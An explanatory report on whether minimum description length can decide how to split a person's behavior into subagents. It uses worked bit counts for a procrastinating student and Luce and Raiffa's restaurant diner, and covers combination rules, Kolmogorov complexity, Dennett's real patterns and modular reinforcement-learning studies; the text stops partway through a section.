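# Minimum description length as a criterion for dividing a person's behavior into subagents

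## What does it mean to divide a person's behavior into subagents?

A subagent is a part of a person that someone models as having preferences or goals of its own. Economists, psychologists, therapists and computer scientists have used subagents to describe people who seem to work against themselves, such as a smoker who destroys a pack of cigarettes and buys another the same day. Observers can usually describe the same behavior in many ways, for example as a single agent who values the future oddly, two agents in conflict, or a collection of habits, and all of these descriptions may predict the same actions. Minimum description length (MDL), a principle from statistics and information theory, is one way to choose between models. It selects the model with the smallest description length, which is the number of bits needed to state the model and then the data with the model's help. Applied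 to people, it would select the division into subagents that gives the shortest account of what they do.

A policy is a rule that gives what a person does in every situation, including situations that never arise. Economists mostly study a special case, the choice function, which gives the option a person picks from every menu. For example, someone might pick television from the menu {work, television, a walk} and work from the menu {work, a walk}. An observer never sees a whole policy, only a record, which is a finite list of situations and what the person did in them.

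A decomposition consists of a set of subagents s₁, …, sₙ and a combination rule F that turns their preferences into one action. Together they must reproduce the person's policy π, so that F(s₁, …, sₙ) gives the action π(h) in every situation h. A single agent is the case n = 1. Two decompositions are behaviorally equivalent if they predict the same action in every situation. No observed choice can then distinguish them. Two decompositions that fit the same past choices can still predict different future ones, so they are not necessarily equivalent. A drive is an everyday motive, such as hunger or ambition, that the modeler wants a subagent to represent.

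### One person's evenings

Suppose a graduate student, Ruth, plans each morning to work on her thesis that evening. Most evenings she watches television instead, but when a chapter is due the next day, she works.

On one reading, Ruth is a single agent who discounts the future. Suppose an evening's work takes 4 units of effort immediately and brings a later benefit of 6, or 10 when a chapter is due, and television counts as zero. Ruth gives full weight to what happens now and half weight to everything later. In the morning both the effort and the benefit lie ahead, so she halves both and prefers work to television. By evening the effort is immediate, so she halves only the benefit.

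A second reading has two subagents, a worker that cares only about the benefit and a comfort-seeker that cares only about the effort. They have equal weight in the morning, but in the evening the comfort-seeker has twice the worker's weight.

In the last reading, no part of Ruth values the thesis. She has three habits: she writes "thesis" in her planner at breakfast, switches on the television when she sits down after dinner, and opens her laptop when the calendar shows a due date tomorrow. When the cues for the last two are both present, she opens the laptop instead of switching on the television.

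| Situation | What Ruth does | One agent (work if positive) | Worker and comfort-seeker (work if positive) | Habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, ordinary day | Plans to work | ½·6 − ½·4 = 1 | ½·6 − ½·4 = 1 | Breakfast habit |
| Evening, ordinary day | Watches television | ½·6 − 4 = −1 | ⅓·6 − ⅔·4 = −⅔ | Television habit |
| Evening before a due date | Works | ½·10 − 4 = 1 | ⅓·10 − ⅔·4 = ⅔ | Due-date habit |

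All three readings fit the record, but they are not all equivalent. If Ruth were offered an evening task with the same effort, a benefit of 9 and no due date, the single agent would take it (½·9 − 4 = ½), while the bundle of habits would watch television. Her choice on one such evening could therefore rule out a reading. But her evening choices could never distinguish the single agent from the worker and comfort-seeker, because the pair's evening sums are always two thirds of the single agent's, whatever the effort and the benefit. The half weight that the single agent gives to later things corresponds to the worker having half the weight of the comfort-seeker.

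It would also help to watch how Ruth handles her own future choices. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) used the choice of a hotel room to distinguish changes of mood from real conflict. A traveler who knows he will want to watch a film tonight normally makes sure his room has a television. Another traveler with the same expectation asks for a room without one, and would pay extra for it. Schelling thought that the first man has something like a manager who treats his successive moods fairly, while the second has only selves with strong views about what happens when another self is in charge.

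Ruth could pay for the room without a television and still be a single agent. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer built a model in which one agent behaves this way. She has a ranking u of outcomes as she sees them in advance and a ranking v of how tempting they are. In the evening she picks whatever maximizes u + v, and resisting temptation lowers her utility. Suppose work has u = 3 and v = 0, and television has u = 0 and v = 2. The room without a television is worth 3 to her, because she works there with nothing to resist. In the room with a television she still works, since 3 is more than 2, but resisting the television subtracts 2, so that room is worth only 1.

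In *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control* (2002), Bénabou and Pycia rewrote this agent as two, a Doer who cares only about v and a Planner who cares about u + v. The two spend effort fighting for control, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total effort. With Ruth's numbers, the Doer wins two times in three. Judged in advance by u, the room with a television is then worth ⅓·3 = 1, as before, and Bénabou and Pycia proved that the match holds for every menu. But the single agent works every evening, and loses some utility by resisting the television, while the pair watches television on two evenings out of three. An observer therefore has to see the evenings as well as the hotel bookings to tell the two descriptions apart.

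### Combination rules

A list of subagents predicts nothing until a combination rule goes with it, and three rules recur in the literature.

Under *taking turns*, one subagent at a time has full control, and something else, such as the time of day or a cue, determines which one. Schelling describes such selves as "alternately in command". This model reproduces Ruth's record without any weights if the worker is in charge at breakfast and before due dates, and the comfort-seeker is in charge on other evenings.

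Under *unanimity*, the person changes what she is doing only if no subagent objects. If the television is on, the comfort-seeker vetoes switching it off. If the laptop is open, the worker vetoes closing it. Ruth therefore carries on with whatever she has started. The essay *Why Not Subagents?* recounts an argument that such committees can represent any system that nobody can exploit but that has no settled preference between some pairs of options.

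Under *weighted pooling*, each subagent assigns a probability to every action, and the rule combines these probabilities. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compared two versions. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling raises each probability to the power of its subagent's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to sum to 1 across actions. If the worker gives working a probability of 0.9 and the comfort-seeker gives it 0.2, equal weights produce 0.55 under linear pooling and 0.6 under logarithmic pooling. Lee and colleagues point out that linear pooling is equivalent to picking one subagent at random each time, according to the weights, and letting it alone decide.

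The rule for combining the subagents' wishes can matter as much as the subagents themselves. *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* reports a simulation of a point moving on a plane, with subagents that want to reach particular spots and lose interest for a while after getting there. At each step the program considered ten random moves. The point visited its goals one after another when the program chose the move that the most eager subagent favored, but it settled in one place when the program added up the wishes of all the subagents. The simulation is a toy that its author offered in a playful spirit, but it shows that an observer who has identified the right subagents can still be badly wrong about the behavior if they assume the wrong rule.

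### Who has used subagent models

Schelling came to the subject from the study of bargaining. *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (Schelling, 1978) describes smokers and dieters as behaving like two people in a continual contest for control, one of whom needs to win only occasionally to spoil the other's plans. He was interested in tactics such as putting the alarm clock across the room or not buying one's own cigarettes. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) adds an example from his boyhood, when a film about Antarctica inspired him to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. He made that decision every night while he was warm, then woke up cold and cursed the boy who had made it.

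Schelling also considered the idea that such selves differ only in how steeply they discount the future, and he found it strained. Someone who scratches his hives, knowing that he will regret it almost at once, would need a discount rate of 100 percent per hour or per minute. In the 1982 lectures, Schelling declined to say whether the selves are real and said only that people act as if there were two. He pointed to the psychiatrist George Ainslie for the fullest treatment of the subject. In 1975 Ainslie had published a theory of impulsiveness based on how people discount delayed rewards.

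Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wanted instead to explain how a mind could work at all. In *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, Minsky (1977) presented a theory he was developing with Seymour Papert, in which the mind is an organized society of very simple, communicating "agents". The *Prologue* to his book *The Society of Mind* goes further and calls each part mindless by itself. These agents are highly specialized, and *Examining the Society of Mind* warns readers against picturing them as people in a community. Many of them would therefore not be subagents in the sense used here, since a part that only does one small job need not prefer anything. Others come close to being subagents. For example, Minsky described keeping himself awake over a dull problem by imagining that a rival was about to solve it, and he explained that his agency for Work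 had used Anger to hold off Sleep.

Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy, works with parts that have histories. "Exiles" hold painful memories, and "protectors" act to keep the person away from anything like the original hurt. The writer Kaj Sotala (2019) drew on this therapy, Minsky and neuroscience in a series of essays, *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*. Sotala objected to arguments that assume humans are agents. In the opening essay, *Sequence introduction*, he described the single agent with beliefs and goals as a useful simplification that fails in some cases.

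A later essay in the series, *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, discusses cases very like Ruth's. Akrasia is the philosophical term for acting against one's own better judgment, and the essay explains it as disagreement among subagents. In one example, a man named Eric learned as a child that refusing people was unsafe. One protector makes him say yes to everything, a second keeps him away from people who might ask, and a third produces exhaustion, which gives him an excuse for not delivering. The essay also counts habits as subagents, such as a habit of checking the phone in response to boredom. The series therefore uses the term for anything from a reflex to a protector shaped by childhood experience. Eric's behavior also doesn't determine how many protectors he has. A different modeler could give him just one, which dislikes being asked for things and has several ways of avoiding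 it.

### Why the choice matters to a helper

How to help Ruth depends on which parts she has, because different parts want different things. If she is one agent who mistakenly gives the future half weight, her friend should hide the remote control. If she is a worker and a comfort-seeker, hiding it favors the worker over the comfort-seeker, and a fairer friend might suggest three evenings for each. If she is a bundle of habits, moving the sofa may be enough to change what she does, without denying any part of her something it wanted.

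Schelling's 1982 lectures are largely about this problem of whose side a helper is on when a person asks now for help in restraining himself later. He thought most familiar cases are easy. Few people hesitate to be firm with a friend who will be late for work if he stays in bed. Other cases are hard, such as the people in the 1980 essay who starve themselves out of vanity and now and then give up and enjoy a good meal in company. He also noticed that his own judgment was biased because he wrote only when he was awake, so nobody spoke for the self that would rather stay in bed. The same bias affects an interviewer who asks Ruth about her goals over breakfast.

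In *Mental subagent implications for AI Safety* (2021), moridinamael, a writer on the forum LessWrong, imagined an AI that could see all of a person's subagents and had to decide which to satisfy. For each subagent, the AI would ask how every other one would feel if that subagent got its way, add up the answers, and perhaps ignore the subagents with very low scores. moridinamael worried that this process might throw out sex or ambition by accident.

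A further difficulty is that the number of critics a subagent has depends on how the modeler divides the person's behavior. If Ruth is modeled as one worker and one comfort-seeker, each has a single critic. If the modeler instead splits the comfort-seeker into three subagents, one wanting rest, one wanting entertainment and one wanting to stop thinking about the thesis, the worker has three critics and may well end up among the parts to ignore, even though Ruth's behavior is the same.

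### The proposal

The number of subagents has to be limited somehow. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, found that multi-self models typically have no testable implications unless the researcher restricts the number of selves, even when the combination rule is fully specified. MDL would supply a limit, because each extra subagent takes bits to describe and is justified only if it saves at least as many bits in describing the person's behavior. The proposal comes in two versions, and an argument against one may not apply to the other.

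In the first version, MDL is the *sole criterion*. The observer scores every candidate decomposition by total description length and accepts the shortest. Fit counts only as part of that total. A decomposition that gets several of Ruth's evenings wrong can still be accepted if it is short enough to offset the length of a list of the exceptions. Ruth's reports about herself and a neuroscientist's measurements have no influence unless the observer adds them to the data.

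In the second version, MDL is a *tie-breaker*. The observer first uses all the other evidence, keeps the decompositions that fit equally well, and then picks the shortest. For Ruth, the evening task with a benefit of 9 might already have ruled out the habits, leaving the discounting agent and the pair of worker and comfort-seeker. Both explanations predict the same actions, so the record takes the same number of bits under either, and the observer picks whichever is shorter to state.

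The claim that brevity should be the sole criterion is stronger than the claim that it should only break ties, because it lets a shorter description win even when it fits the person's behavior somewhat less well. Using brevity as a tie-breaker assumes only that the shorter description is more likely to be right when the evidence can't decide between the two. But that assumption is harder to check. If the shorter description of Ruth is wrong, none of her choices will ever reveal the mistake, and her friend will keep hiding the remote control because of it.

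## How is the length of a subagent description measured?

To compare the lengths of two descriptions of Ruth, an observer must measure both the same way. MDL counts the bits that a sender who has Ruth's record must transmit so that a receiver who knows only what situations she was in can reconstruct what she did. Word counts are unreliable because "comfort-seeker" may need no explanation or a page of it, depending on what the reader already knows.

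### Codes and probabilities

Any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the statistician Peter Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 zeros and ones. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones but no other pattern. A code suited to that ratio shortens it to about 7,200 bits.

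A code gives each possible message its own string of bits. No string may be the beginning of another, so that the receiver can tell where each one ends. Only two strings are one bit long and only four are two bits long, so giving a short string to one message forces longer strings on others. Probabilities involve the same trade-off, because they must sum to 1 and raising one means lowering others. For every probability distribution P there is a code in which message x takes −log₂ P(x) bits, apart from rounding, and every code corresponds to a distribution in the same way. A message with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. If M messages are equally probable, each takes log₂ M bits.

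Suppose a model of Ruth gives television a probability of 0.8 and work a probability of 0.2 on ordinary evenings. Encoding an evening of television then takes 0.32 bits, and encoding an evening of work takes 2.32. If she watches television on eight evenings out of ten, the whole record takes 7.2 bits, compared with 10 bits under a model that gives each action a probability of 0.5.

The sender and receiver have to agree on the code before the data arrive, because afterwards anyone can devise a code that writes the whole record as the single digit 1. A code chosen in advance rarely saves many bits by luck. Grünwald shows that a code can shorten at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all sequences of a given length by more than k bits, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a series of coin tosses is below one in a million. An observer breaks the rule of agreeing on the code first by watching Ruth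 for a month, inventing a new kind of subagent to fit her, and then treating it as if it had been in the code from the start.

### The two-part code

Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978 in *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description*, according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019). Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a closely related method, minimum message length, ten years earlier, but Rissanen developed his ideas mostly independently.

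Rissanen's original version uses a two-part code. The sender first describes a hypothesis H and then describes the data D with its help, and the observer picks the hypothesis that minimizes

L(H) + L(D|H).

Grünwald illustrates the trade-off by fitting curves to points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors, which the sender also has to transmit. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through all n points, but the sender has to transmit all its coefficients. The total is usually smallest for a fairly simple curve with small errors. Similarly, adding subagents makes the model longer to describe but can reduce the errors left to transmit.

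The length of the data given the hypothesis, L(D|H), is fairly easy to define. If the hypothesis gives the data a probability, the natural length is −log₂ P(D|H), which statisticians already use to measure fit. The length of the hypothesis, L(H), is much harder to define because the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, and the two-part principle alone doesn't determine which code to use. Grünwald calls this version of MDL "crude" for that reason.

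### Kolmogorov complexity and its computable stand-ins

One answer is to use a general-purpose programming language as the code, which allows for every possible regularity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a given language, that outputs it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the idea in the 1960s, and Kolmogorov's paper was one of Rissanen's inspirations. For Ruth, it would be the length of the shortest program that reproduces her policy, whether or not that program contains anything like a subagent.

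Nobody can use this measure directly, because no program can find the shortest program for every object. Someone who finds a short program for an object knows that the object's complexity is at most that program's length, but generally cannot rule out a shorter one. Practical versions of MDL therefore use a narrower code, in which the observer can always compute the shortest description. These versions miss any regularity that the narrower code cannot express.

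The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is the simplest of these stand-ins. For a model with k adjustable numbers and a record of n observations, its length in bits is

−log₂ P(D | best fit) + (k/2) log₂ n.

The penalty comes from how precisely the sender has to state each number. A record of n observations typically determines a number only to within about 1/√n, so extra decimal places waste bits, and stating the number to that precision takes about ½ log₂ n bits. With 100 evenings of data, each number takes 3.3 bits. Another subagent for Ruth, with two numbers for what it wants and one for its weight, adds about 10 bits, so it is worth including only if it makes her record at least about 1,000 times more probable.

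BIC is a rough guide, however. It omits a constant that doesn't grow with the data, and for subagents that constant may be most of the description length. For example, BIC would add nothing for a person's ranking of ten dishes, because it doesn't count a ranking as an adjustable number. BIC also treats all models with the same k as equally complex. Grünwald describes an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt that compared Fechner's and Stevens' laws, which relate the strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels. Each law has two adjustable numbers. The experimenters fitted both laws to many samples of four points generated from Fechner's law, and Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of them because it can match more patterns, including accidental ones. Two combination rules with the same number of weights might also differ in how many patterns they can match.

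Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) accounts for that flexibility. For every possible record, the observer finds the member of the model that fits it best and notes the probability that member gives to the record. These probabilities usually add up to more than 1, because each record has its own best fit. The base-2 logarithm of the sum is the model's complexity, and the length of the actual record is −log₂ P(D | best fit) plus that complexity.

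Suppose Ruth either watches television or works on each of two evenings, and a model assigns television the same unknown probability both times. When that probability is fitted separately to each possible record, the model gives a probability of 1 to two evenings of television, 1 to two evenings of work, and ¼ to each of the two mixed records. These sum to 2.5, so the model's complexity is 1.3 bits. A second model that fixes the probability at one half has a sum of 1 and a complexity of 0. If Ruth watches television both evenings, her record takes 1.3 bits to describe with the first model and 2 with the second. If she watches only once, it takes 3.3 bits with the first and still 2 with the second.

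NML removes much of the arbitrariness of the two-part code, because the complexity depends only on which behavior a model can produce, not on how anyone writes the model down. This is also a serious limitation for subagents. If only the evening weights of Ruth's worker and comfort-seeker can vary, the pair can produce exactly the same choices as the single agent with an adjustable discount. NML gives the two models the same complexity, and BIC gives them the same penalty. Grünwald and Roos add a term for the model's label, but they suggest giving every label the same probability when there are only a few models to compare.

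The more rigorous forms of MDL therefore don't help an observer use brevity to choose between behaviorally equivalent decompositions. The choice depends entirely on L(H), the part of crude MDL that lacks a principled code.

### What a subagent description has to include

A two-part description of a person as several subagents has four costs.

The message starts with the number of subagents, so that the receiver knows how many to expect. Grünwald gives a simple code for whole numbers in which n takes 2 log₂ n + 1 bits, which is 1 bit for one subagent, 3 for two and 5 for four.

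The sender then states what each subagent wants. A complete ranking of N options takes log₂ N! bits, which is 21.8 for ten options. Subagents with simple interests can need far fewer bits. If the code already lists sixteen features an outcome might have, such as effort or risk, then a subagent that cares about only one of them takes 4 bits to describe.

The description must include the combination rule and its weights and cues. Choosing among eight standard rules takes 3 bits. When the subagents take turns, the description must also specify which one is in charge at each time, and if the turns follow no simple pattern, this schedule can take more bits than describing the subagents.

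The rest of the description encodes the choices that the model leaves unexplained. If the model gives probabilities, this part is −log₂ P(D|H) bits long. If it makes definite predictions, the sender lists each occasion when a prediction fails and what the person did instead.

With these made-up but reasonable bit counts, the two equivalent readings of Ruth differ by only 2 bits. The single-agent reading takes 15.3 bits: 1 for the number of agents, 8 for the two features the agent cares about, 3 for a rule about how it treats the future, and 3.3 for the size of the discount if there are 100 evenings of data. The reading with a worker and a comfort-seeker takes 17.3 bits: 3 for the number of agents, 8 for their features, 3 for the combination rule, and 3.3 for their evening weights. The single-agent reading is shorter only because encoding "one" takes 2 fewer bits than encoding "two".

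### A diner in bits

An example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's book *Games and Decisions* (1957) is small enough that its description can be counted in full. A restaurant customer chooses chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but chooses steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. No single ordering of the dishes produces both choices, because the first requires chicken to rank above steak and the second requires the opposite. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, describe him with two orderings and a trigger dish. He uses one ordering when the trigger is on the menu and the other when it isn't.

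Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler count orderings, not bits, so the figures below are this report's own calculations. Suppose the kitchen can make ten dishes and the menu can list any one or more of them, which gives 1,023 possible menus. The diner ranks chicken first and steak second, but swaps them when frog's legs are on the menu.

| Description of the diner | What the sender transmits | Bits |
|---|---|---|
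| A table of all his choices | One dish for each of 1,023 menus | 2,290 |
| One ordering with exceptions | Ordering (21.8), which menus it gets wrong (552) | 574 |
| Two orderings and a trigger | Two orderings (43.6), trigger dish (3.3) | 47 |
| One ordering, a trigger and a swap | Ordering (21.8), trigger dish (3.3), which two dishes change places (5.5) | 31 |

The table of choices takes many bits because there are 1,023 menus, and recording the choice from a menu of k dishes takes log₂ k bits. A single ordering takes few bits to state, but it predicts the wrong choice on the 128 menus that include chicken, steak and frog's legs together. Specifying which 128 of the 1,023 menus are exceptions takes 552 bits, even before the sender says what the diner ate. But the exceptions follow a pattern, which the sender can describe in few bits by naming the trigger.

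Describing the swap takes 16.3 fewer bits than sending the second ordering in full, because the diner's two orderings are nearly the same and the full ordering repeats information the receiver already has. If the two orderings had nothing in common, the sender would have to transmit both, and the 47-bit description would be hard to shorten. A gap of 16.3 bits means that the swap description has about 80,000 times the prior probability of the other under this code.

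All these totals omit the few bits needed to specify which kind of description follows. They also depend on how efficiently the sender encodes each description. For example, the ordering for menus without frog's legs doesn't need to include frog's legs, so the sender could leave them out and reduce 47 bits to 44.

The counts also assume that the observer has seen the diner choose from every menu. If the observer has seen him choose from only twenty menus of four dishes each, listing those choices takes 40 bits, so the two complete orderings aren't worth stating. One ordering takes 28 bits with one exception and 33 with two, while the description with the trigger and swap takes 31. The shortest description is therefore one ordering with at most one lapse until the observer has seen two exceptions, when the trigger becomes worth including. That would take about sixty menus on average, since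 only one four-dish menu in thirty has chicken, steak and frog's legs together.

### Two subagents or one person who reads the menu?

The 31-bit description can be read as containing one subagent or two. One observer could expand it into two complete orderings and say that the diner has two subagents who disagree only about steak and chicken. Another could say that he has one set of preferences and that something about frog's legs changes his mind. Both would be transmitting the same 31 bits. An observer can use MDL to select the description, but needs a separate convention for when a modified ordering counts as another subagent.

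Kalai and colleagues mention an explanation that the economist Amartya Sen gave in 1993, which he called the "epistemic value of the menu". The diner sees frog's legs on the menu and infers that the kitchen probably knows how to cook, so its steak is probably good. On this reading, his preferences don't conflict, because he has always preferred good steak to chicken and chicken to bad steak.

On Sen's reading, the diner needs one ordering of eleven items, because good steak and bad steak count separately. That ordering takes 25.3 bits. Specifying which dish gives the diner information and which dish the information is about takes another 6.6, for a total of 31.9. Building into the code that everyone prefers good steak to bad saves 1 bit, so the learner's description is 30.9 bits long, compared with 30.6 for the swap.

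A difference of 0.3 bits is too small to decide how many subagents the diner has. Menus can't settle it either, because the two descriptions predict the same choice from each of the 1,023 menus, but their predictions may well differ in other situations. Suppose a friend tells the diner that the chef is excellent, and the menu has no frog's legs. The learner should order steak, while a diner who switches to a second preference ordering only when frog's legs are on the menu should still order chicken. The two descriptions therefore give the same choice function but different policies, and an observer can tell them apart by looking at more than menus.

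Kalai and colleagues accept Sen's point that an observer sometimes needs information from outside the choices. They also admit that counting orderings is crude, and they say their account of the diner is appealing partly because it is so easy to describe when each ordering applies. A count in bits reflects that ease, since a trigger takes 3.3 bits to describe while an irregular schedule could take hundreds.

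### How much depends on the language

Every figure so far depends on a code that somebody chose. A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity seems to limit the damage. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A, and K_B(x) is the same for B. The constant doesn't depend on x. The proof is short. Someone writes an interpreter for A in language B, and from then on any program in A will run in B with the interpreter placed in front of it. The complexity in B is therefore never greater than the complexity in A plus the length of the interpreter. An interpreter in the other direction gives the other half of the result.

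For very long data the constant hardly matters. If a record takes a million bits, an interpreter of 1,000 bits changes the total by a tenth of a percent. But the theorem doesn't limit how large the constant can be. An interpreter must contain everything one language has built in and the other lacks, and a language can have anything built in. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a language could even encode someone's favorite account of a person as the single digit 0.

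The constant is a greater problem for comparing descriptions than for measuring one, because a change of language can lengthen one description and shorten its rival. The theorem guarantees that two descriptions keep their order only if the gap between them is larger than the lengths of the two interpreters added together. Describing the diner with two complete orderings takes 16.3 bits more than using the swap, which is about two characters of ordinary text. A language with a built-in instruction for choosing between orderings, but none for exchanging two items in a list, could easily reverse that result. For Ruth the gap was 2 bits, and a code that treated pairs of agents as the normal case would reverse it. Grünwald makes the same complaint about Kolmogorov complexity in general, that with small samples the theorem guarantees little and the choice of hypothesis may depend on details of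 a language's syntax.

More data can overcome a bad choice of language if the rival descriptions predict different behavior. The constant stays the same, while the extra bits needed to correct poor predictions accumulate with every observation. Grünwald reports that for a wide range of models, any fixed code will eventually lead the two-part method to the true hypothesis, provided that the hypothesis is among the candidates and has a finite length in that code. This may take a long time. If a wrong account of Ruth needs half a bit more per evening than the right one but starts with an advantage of 1,000 bits, it will stay ahead for 2,000 evenings, about five and a half years. If the two accounts predict the same behavior, more data will never remove the advantage.

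A bad choice of language can do a lot of harm if later evidence never corrects it. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent, considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a language that gives about half the total weight to an environment in which any departure from some chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy, however foolish, as long as it expects more than a tiny reward ε from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never learns that doing so wouldn't end its rewards. The rigged language can still be close to an ordinary one, at least in one direction, since an interpreter for the ordinary language takes only 10 bits in the rigged one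 when ε is a thousandth of the maximum reward.

Leike and Hutter contrast this with pure prediction, where changing the language changes the bound on the number of errors by only a constant, because a predictor receives the right answer after every guess. Someone choosing between equivalent decompositions of Ruth is closer to AIXI's position, because observing her on later evenings never shows that the choice was wrong.

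It would help if some language were the natural one to use. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find one. He imagined languages simulating one another, with a simulation more probable when its interpreter is shorter, and looked for a stable distribution over languages that would result. He found that none exists. Leike and Hutter also consider accepting only languages with short interpreters to and from some reference language, but then somebody has to choose the reference language.

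An observer can still fix a limited code before looking at the data, then check whether the result holds in other codes that seem equally sensible. The conclusion that the diner has some kind of ordering and trigger would probably hold, since a table of his choices is over 2,200 bits longer than either version of that description. The preference for a swap over a second complete ordering might not hold. The 2-bit difference between the two readings of Ruth would disappear in a code that gives "one" and "two" the same length.

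## Why might the shortest description find real inner agents?

An observer who prefers the shorter account of Ruth needs some reason to think that brevity has anything to do with what goes on inside her. The case for thinking so has three premises:

1. Minds consist largely of parts that they use again and again.
2. Reused parts shorten a description of the mind, because the sender can describe a part once and afterwards just refer to it.
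3. The shortest description of a person's behavior has the same parts as the shortest description of the mechanism that produces it.

If all three are true, an observer who compresses Ruth's behavior as far as possible will end up with a list of her actual parts. Simulations give some support to the claim that minds have reusable parts, and the claim that reuse saves bits follows mostly from arithmetic, but the step from behavior to mechanism is weak.

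### When is a pattern real?

The argument's philosophical basis is Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay *Real Patterns*. Dennett asked whether beliefs and desires really exist or are only a convenient way of talking, and his answer relied on compression, as MDL does. He proposed that a pattern in data is real if the data have a description shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody has found that description.

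His example was a picture of 900 dots, printed as alternating black and white squares with some of the dots wrong at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, describing the squares takes a few bits and naming the nine exceptions takes about 70. If 25% are wrong, the exceptions take about 725 bits, so mentioning the squares still saves something. At 50%, naming the exceptions takes about as many bits as listing every dot, so the pattern is gone.

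Dennett argued that beliefs and desires pass this test because people use them to predict one another fairly well with little effort. Subagents can pass it too. For the restaurant customer, two orderings and a trigger are far shorter than a table of his choices, but so is a single ordering with a list of exceptions. Both descriptions pass Dennett's test, which accepts any description shorter than the full list, whereas MDL accepts only the shortest.

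Dennett accepted that rival patterns in the same data could both be real. He imagined two observers who find different patterns, each dismissing as noise some of what the other explains. Suppose one observer's account of Ruth takes 15 bits to state and gets 10 of 100 evenings wrong, while the other's takes 17 bits and gets 10 different evenings wrong. Specifying which 10 evenings an account gets wrong takes 44 bits, so the totals are 59 and 61 bits, both well below the 100 bits needed to list every evening separately. The two observers credit Ruth with different motives and make different predictions for 20 evenings. On Dennett's view, the choice between the accounts depends on which errors an observer can tolerate, and there may be no deeper fact about which motives are Ruth's.

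This is a problem for anyone who hopes that MDL will reveal a person's one true set of subagents. MDL selects the 59-bit account, but nothing in Dennett's essay makes that account more real than the one that is 2 bits longer. Dennett also didn't think that a pattern in behavior needs a matching structure in the head. He contrasted his view with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought beliefs are real only if the pattern in behavior also appears, more clearly, in the brain. Calling Ruth's comfort-seeker a real pattern in Dennett's sense is therefore a claim about her evenings, not her brain. A claim about *inner* agents has to meet Fodor's standard, so it needs evidence about how minds work.

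### Do minds have separate, reusable parts?

Separate parts may help an agent learn, which is one reason to expect them. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated agents on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different spot. Each agent had four internal levels, comparable to water or blood sugar, which fell slightly with every step. It had to raise all four from 0.5 to 5 and keep them there during a run of 30,000 steps. The agents used reinforcement learning, gradually improving their estimates of how much reward each move would bring.

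One agent had a single neural network, whose reward depended on a combined measure of all four needs. The modular agent had four networks, each with a reward that depended on only one need. At every step the program added the four networks' estimates for each possible move and normally took the move with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable numbers.

The single network did better when it had a longer initial period of making many random moves. The modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing each need takes the agent to places its other needs would not have led it to, so it explores without being told to. Halfway through another test, they fixed one of the internal levels at 20, which the networks had never encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, while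 the single network lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

The same researchers published a fuller version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), with simulations in various environments. It reports that modular agents also coped well as the number of conflicting needs increased, and suggests that these advantages may explain why people have long described humans as having multiple selves. A later review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the modules as independent sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an action, which is a fitting label because each module has its own goal.

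These results show that evolution could have had a reason to build separate drives, but testing whether it did requires models fitted to real animals and people. The experimenters chose the four needs and gave each one a network, so the number of subagents was part of the design. The 2022 comparison also changed how need was measured, along with the architecture. The single network used the square root of the summed fourth powers of the four shortfalls, while each module used the square of its own shortfall. If two levels were each 2 below target and the other two were on target, the single network's need was about 5.7 and the modules' needs added up to 8. The two agents therefore had slightly different goals, which might account for some of the difference in performance.

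An online essay, *Selection processes for subagents*, describes how selection might favor separate modules working in parallel when an important fact about the environment stays hidden until late and the best responses to its possible values require mostly different computation. For example, an animal that can't tell until the last moment whether it will need to fight or hide might benefit from working out both plans at once. However, such modules have little in common, so describing their shared parts only once would save few bits.

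Compression might itself lead a mind to divide. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, started from the many theories in psychology that distinguish habit from deliberation. They trained simulated agents to maximize

E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)],

where E[R] is expected total reward, π is the policy that chooses the agent's actions, π₀ is a default policy, and λ is the weight given to brevity. The expression in square brackets is a two-part code. It measures the length of the default policy plus the length of the corrections that turn it into the policy the agent actually follows. Each policy had its own neural network, and both networks received the same information. The experimenters kept the default policy simple by adding noise to its network, which made complicated policies costly.

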